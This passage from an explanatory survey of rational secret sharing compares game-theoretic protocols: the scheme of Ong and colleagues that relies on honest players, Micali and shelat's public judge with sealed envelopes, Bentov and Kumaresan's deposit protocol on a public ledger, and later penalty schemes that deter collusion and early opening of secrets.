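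If player 50 withholds its share, only 49 shares are public, so players 51 to 100 stay silent and nobody learns the secret. This threat is credible even for the selfish players among them, because each has only 50 shares including its own, and broadcasting would only help the others. Player 50 therefore does better to broadcast its share, as long as at least one later player is likely to be honest.

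Nobody needs to know which players are honest. Ong and colleagues assume that each player is independently honest with the same probability. If that probability is 5%, the chance that players 51 to 100 are all selfish is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. In that case, they learn the secret and players 1 to 50 do not.

### How many honest players it takes

In this model, a player gains a fixed amount by learning the secret and loses a fixed amount for each other player who learns it. If U+ is 4 and U is 1, a player loses 3 in total when all the others learn the secret, so U−− can be as low as −3. Broadcasting then has an expected utility of at least 0.923 × 1 − 0.077 × 3 = 0.69, compared with 0 for silence. If we ignore guesses and forgeries, broadcasting is better than silence whenever the chance that all the later players are selfish is below 1/4.

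An average of three honest players in 100 meets this condition. If U+ is 100, the limit falls to 1/100, which requires an average of about nine honest players in 100. The instructions stay the same, so the designer only has to know that the group is honest enough.

A very low failure rate requires more honest players, but the number hardly depends on the size of the group. If about half the players speak in the second step, a failure rate of one in a million requires about 24 honest players in a group of 100, 27 in a group of 1,000 and 28 in a group of a million. The method is therefore of little use to small groups. The threshold must also be well below n. If 99 of 100 shares were needed, only two players would speak in the second step, and if 5% of the players were honest, both speakers would be selfish 90% of the time.

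### An exact equilibrium with a known last round

The protocol can run in two rounds because the order of speakers within each step does not matter. Although everyone knows which round is last, Halpern and Teague's backward induction never starts, because an honest player will speak in that round.

The equilibrium is a version of trembling-hand equilibrium that gives each player a set of acceptable strategies instead of a single one. Selfish players in the second step may do anything once the first m − 1 shares have been revealed. Each player has a best response within its own set, whichever acceptable strategies the others choose.

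Kol and Naor's protocol for players who speak in turn allows a small gain from cheating. Ong and colleagues reject this, arguing that if one player pursues a small gain, others may find opportunities for larger ones. They instead accept a small chance that some players never learn the secret.

In an earlier version with the same title, Ong, Parkes and colleagues (2008) considered only players who might stop early but would not send false shares. They had in mind people who can disconnect a computer but lack the time or skill to reprogram it. The 2009 version adds tags that let players check one another's shares. A player might still forge a tag by luck, but the equilibrium remains exact because a player in the first step who tries and fails prevents everyone, including itself, from learning the secret. In Kol and Naor's protocol, the forger already knows the secret and loses nothing by trying.

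The protocol is weak against collusion. Player 50 can hear the first 49 shares, withhold its own and combine it with player 51's, so that only those two have 51 shares. Ong and colleagues leave protection against coalitions to future work.

### Players who expect different equilibria

In *Purely Rational Secret Sharing*, Micali and shelat (2009) object that earlier protocols rely on the players' beliefs as well as their rationality. When a game has several Nash equilibria, the players may not all expect the same one to be played.

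Gordon and Katz's decoy protocol has unintended equilibria, including one in which player 1 can try to cheat in the first iteration without being punished and another in which player 2 can. Suppose each player expects the equilibrium that favours it. Both then stay silent in the first iteration, and each responds to the other's silence by never cooperating again. Each has played a best response to what it expected, but both get a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

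A strict equilibrium has the same problem, because strictness gives a player no reason to expect that the others will comply.

Micali and shelat therefore want iterated deletion to leave each player with essentially one strategy, whatever the order of deletion. Each player must still believe that the other will avoid dominated strategies, but no longer has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind.

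### Envelopes opened in public

Their solution for two players uses what they call a verifiable trusted party, which they compare to a judge. It has no memory and carries out a fixed list of actions in plain view. For simplicity, suppose first that the dealer can seal envelopes in a way nobody can fake. The dealer splits the secret into two halves and gives each player an unlimited supply of envelopes containing that player's half. Each player hands the judge an envelope. The judge opens the envelopes if both are genuine and destroys them otherwise. Handing over a genuine envelope is then the best choice whatever the other player does.

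Micali and shelat could not find a way to replace the unlimited sealed envelopes with ordinary ones and digital signatures without upsetting the proof. Their full protocol needs only one envelope with the dealer's seal:

1. The dealer masks the secret with a random number that both players know, then splits the result into two halves k times, differently each time. For each split, each player gets two envelopes in random order, one with its half and one with a random check value.
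2. Each player also gets a list of the other player's check values and where they are. Player 1's list has the dealer's seal, and a tag protects player 2's.
3. The players hand everything to the judge, who opens the lists and then the envelopes with check values. If anything is wrong, the judge destroys the rest.
4. Otherwise, the judge opens the halves. The players combine each pair, take the most common result and remove the mask.

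To make the other player accept a false secret, a player must alter about half of its halves without touching a check value, and it cannot tell which are which. Micali and shelat put the chance of success at 2^(−k/2). With the example payoffs, k = 5 is enough to deter cheating. If U+ is a million, k = 40 is enough, whereas the decoy protocol would need about a million iterations. The designer still needs an upper limit on the payoffs, but it can be very rough.

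The players can't count on a second attempt if one of them cheats. Once the judge has opened player 1's list, player 2 knows which of its own envelopes hold real halves. In a second attempt, player 2 could replace them all without failing a check, so player 1 would learn nothing. Using the judge again would also slightly reduce player 1's utility, so it has no reason to do so. Player 2 knows this and submits genuine envelopes the first time, and player 1's best response is to do the same. Micali and shelat published this argument as a sketch.

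### How far the judge differs from a mediator

A mediator sees the shares privately, so the players must trust it to keep the secret and to announce it honestly. But the judge never learns the secret, because the opened envelopes show only the masked version. Everyone can also see whether the judge follows the rules, and players can choose among many judges, since a judge needs no prior knowledge.

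Micali and shelat point out that such a judge could also provide simultaneous broadcast by collecting two sealed messages and opening both. Protocols that assume simultaneous broadcast therefore assume something similar. But their own judge also tests what the players submit, then either opens everything or destroys it, and this all-or-nothing decision is the mediator's main job. Public scrutiny may also come too late. If a judge lets one player look inside the envelopes and then burns them, the other player can see the misconduct but cannot recover the secret.

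Other devices come closer to replacing a mediator. Ong and colleagues report that Lepinski, Micali and others used ideal envelopes to make joint computation fair. Lepinski, Izmalkov and Micali used ballot boxes, which shuffle sealed envelopes, to replace the mediator in any game without changing the players' incentives. Secret sharing is easy with a mediator, so it is also possible with ballot boxes.

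None of these additions stops the players from bargaining over which protocol to use. Micali and shelat imagine that Bill Gates values a secret at $1,000 if others learn it too and at $1 billion if only he learns it. He might refuse to take part unless the others agree to a protocol that favours him 99 times out of 100. Micali and shelat rule this out by assuming that the bargaining has only one possible outcome.

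### A deposit that a silent player loses

Micali and shelat exclude fines from the problem, but a fine can deter a player who has already learned the secret. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014), Bentov and Kumaresan use a public ledger to hold deposits. One player deposits coins that another can claim before a deadline by publishing a specified value. If nobody claims the coins, the ledger returns them.

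The dealer first publishes a commitment to each share so that the ledger can check whether a published share is genuine. In the most obvious protocol, each player deposits q coins, which the other can claim by publishing its own share. This fails because player 2 can wait for player 1's deposit, make none of its own, and then publish its share to claim the q coins. Player 1 then pays q coins for a share it should have received for free.

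Bentov and Kumaresan prevent this by changing what player 2 must publish:

1. Player 1 deposits q, which player 2 can claim by publishing both shares before a late deadline.
2. Player 2 deposits q, which player 1 can claim by publishing its own share before an early deadline.
3. Player 1 publishes its share and takes player 2's deposit. Player 2 now knows the secret.
4. Player 2 publishes both shares and takes player 1's deposit. Player 1 now knows the secret too.

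If player 2 makes no deposit, player 1 does not publish and player 2 cannot claim anything. If both follow the instructions, each ends with as many coins as it started with.

Bentov and Kumaresan leave the size of q open. In step 4, a selfish player 2 compares U+ without the deposit to U with it, so q must be more than U+ − U. With the example payoffs this is 3. If q is 4 and each coin is worth one unit of payoff, the results are:

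| What happens | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 1 | 1 |
| Only player 1 publishes | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Player 1 does not publish | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 therefore publishes in step 4. Player 1 expects this and publishes in step 3. Backward induction now leads to cooperation, even though the players speak in turn and everyone knows which step is last. The false-secret attack also fails, because the ledger accepts only true shares and, if one player stops, the other knows that it does not have the secret.

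The designer still needs an upper limit on U+, because a deposit of 4 will not deter a player whose U+ is 100. A deposit of 100 will deter that player, and the protocol still has four steps. Setting the limit too high locks up more money for a while but does not add rounds.

Because the shares become public, outsiders can read the secret too. The dealer can prevent this by masking the secret, as the dealer in Micali and shelat's protocol does.

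### Deposits in larger groups

With three players, a simple chain of deposits fails if players 1 and 2 collude. They can learn player 3's share and then withhold player 2's share. This costs them nothing, because the only deposit they fail to claim is one that player 1 made to player 2.

In the corrected version, players 1 and 2 each deposit q for player 3, who must publish all three shares to claim the deposits. Player 3 deposits 2q for player 2, who must publish the first two shares, and player 2 deposits q for player 1, who must publish the first share. The players claim in the order 1, 2, 3. If player 3 stops after learning the secret, it loses 2q and each of the others gains q.

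When all n players' shares are needed, the most any one player must deposit in total is (n − 1)q. With ten players and q = 4, two of them must each lock up 36 coins. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan later made this arrangement more efficient. The penalty must also exceed a coalition's combined gain.

### What the players must trust the ledger to do

The players must trust the ledger to check shares correctly, prevent anyone from spending the same coins twice, and never reverse a payment, but it does not need to know the secret or keep anything private. Bentov and Kumaresan say that PayPal or a central bank could do the same job, so a public ledger mainly spreads the trust among many computers.

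The ledger must also record messages on time. Suppose player 1 publishes its share just before the early deadline, but the ledger records it too late. Player 2 can read the share, get its own deposit back and still claim player 1's deposit. With q = 4, player 2 ends up with 5 and player 1 with −3. The players must therefore set deadlines that allow for the longest possible delay. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which proposes deposits to deter collusion among robots and other embodied agents, similarly assumes that the ledger confirms transactions within a bounded time and that the contract platform is secure and correctly implemented.

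### Penalties for opening a secret too early

Deposits can also discourage players from pooling their shares too early, for example to read sealed bids before an auction closes. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) call this problem the dual of rational secret sharing. The players place deposits in a smart contract, a program that runs on a public ledger. If one colluder proves before the release date that another helped recover the secret, the contract confiscates the other's deposit.

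Collusion is difficult to prove. A signed share is not enough, because colluders can remove the signatures or use secure computation to recover the secret without showing one another their shares. A dishonest dealer could also frame an innocent player, since the dealer knows every share.

Dziembowski and colleagues therefore make recovery depend on an enormous number of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. They assume that a single machine can calculate these quickly but a secure computation cannot. One colluder must then do the work on its own machine, and that colluder's record of the work can serve as evidence against another colluder. The scheme also protects innocent players from false accusations. It cannot help if one person controls enough shares to recover the secret, because nobody else can inform on them. The paper does not calculate how large the deposits should be.

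Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025) propose two more mechanisms to deter this kind of collusion among rational and malicious players. *Breaking Omertà* (2025) also relies on colluders exposing one another with cryptographic proofs, but it considers that they might bind themselves to a plot through arrangements similar to smart contracts.

*When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the penalty must be when players share a key that protects many secrets. Its main example is a committee that decrypts blockchain transactions only after fixing their order. If enough members colluded, they could sell a trader early access to the transactions. The penalty must cover the value of everything a single leak reveals, with value from later periods discounted.

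In one of their examples, early access is worth $50,000 per period and each period's value is 95% of the one before. If every period has its own key, a penalty of $50,000 is enough to deter a leak. A key that lasts for four periods requires about $185,000, and one that never expires requires $1 million. A fine of $500,000 that colluders have a 40% chance of paying has an expected cost of $200,000, so it deters leaks of the first two kinds of key but not of the key that never expires. Changing keys often can therefore be much cheaper than demanding larger deposits.

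These figures assume that a leak becomes public and that the colluders then lose their places on the committee. If they could pay the penalty once and stay, they could also sell every later key, and changing keys often would no longer reduce the penalty needed.
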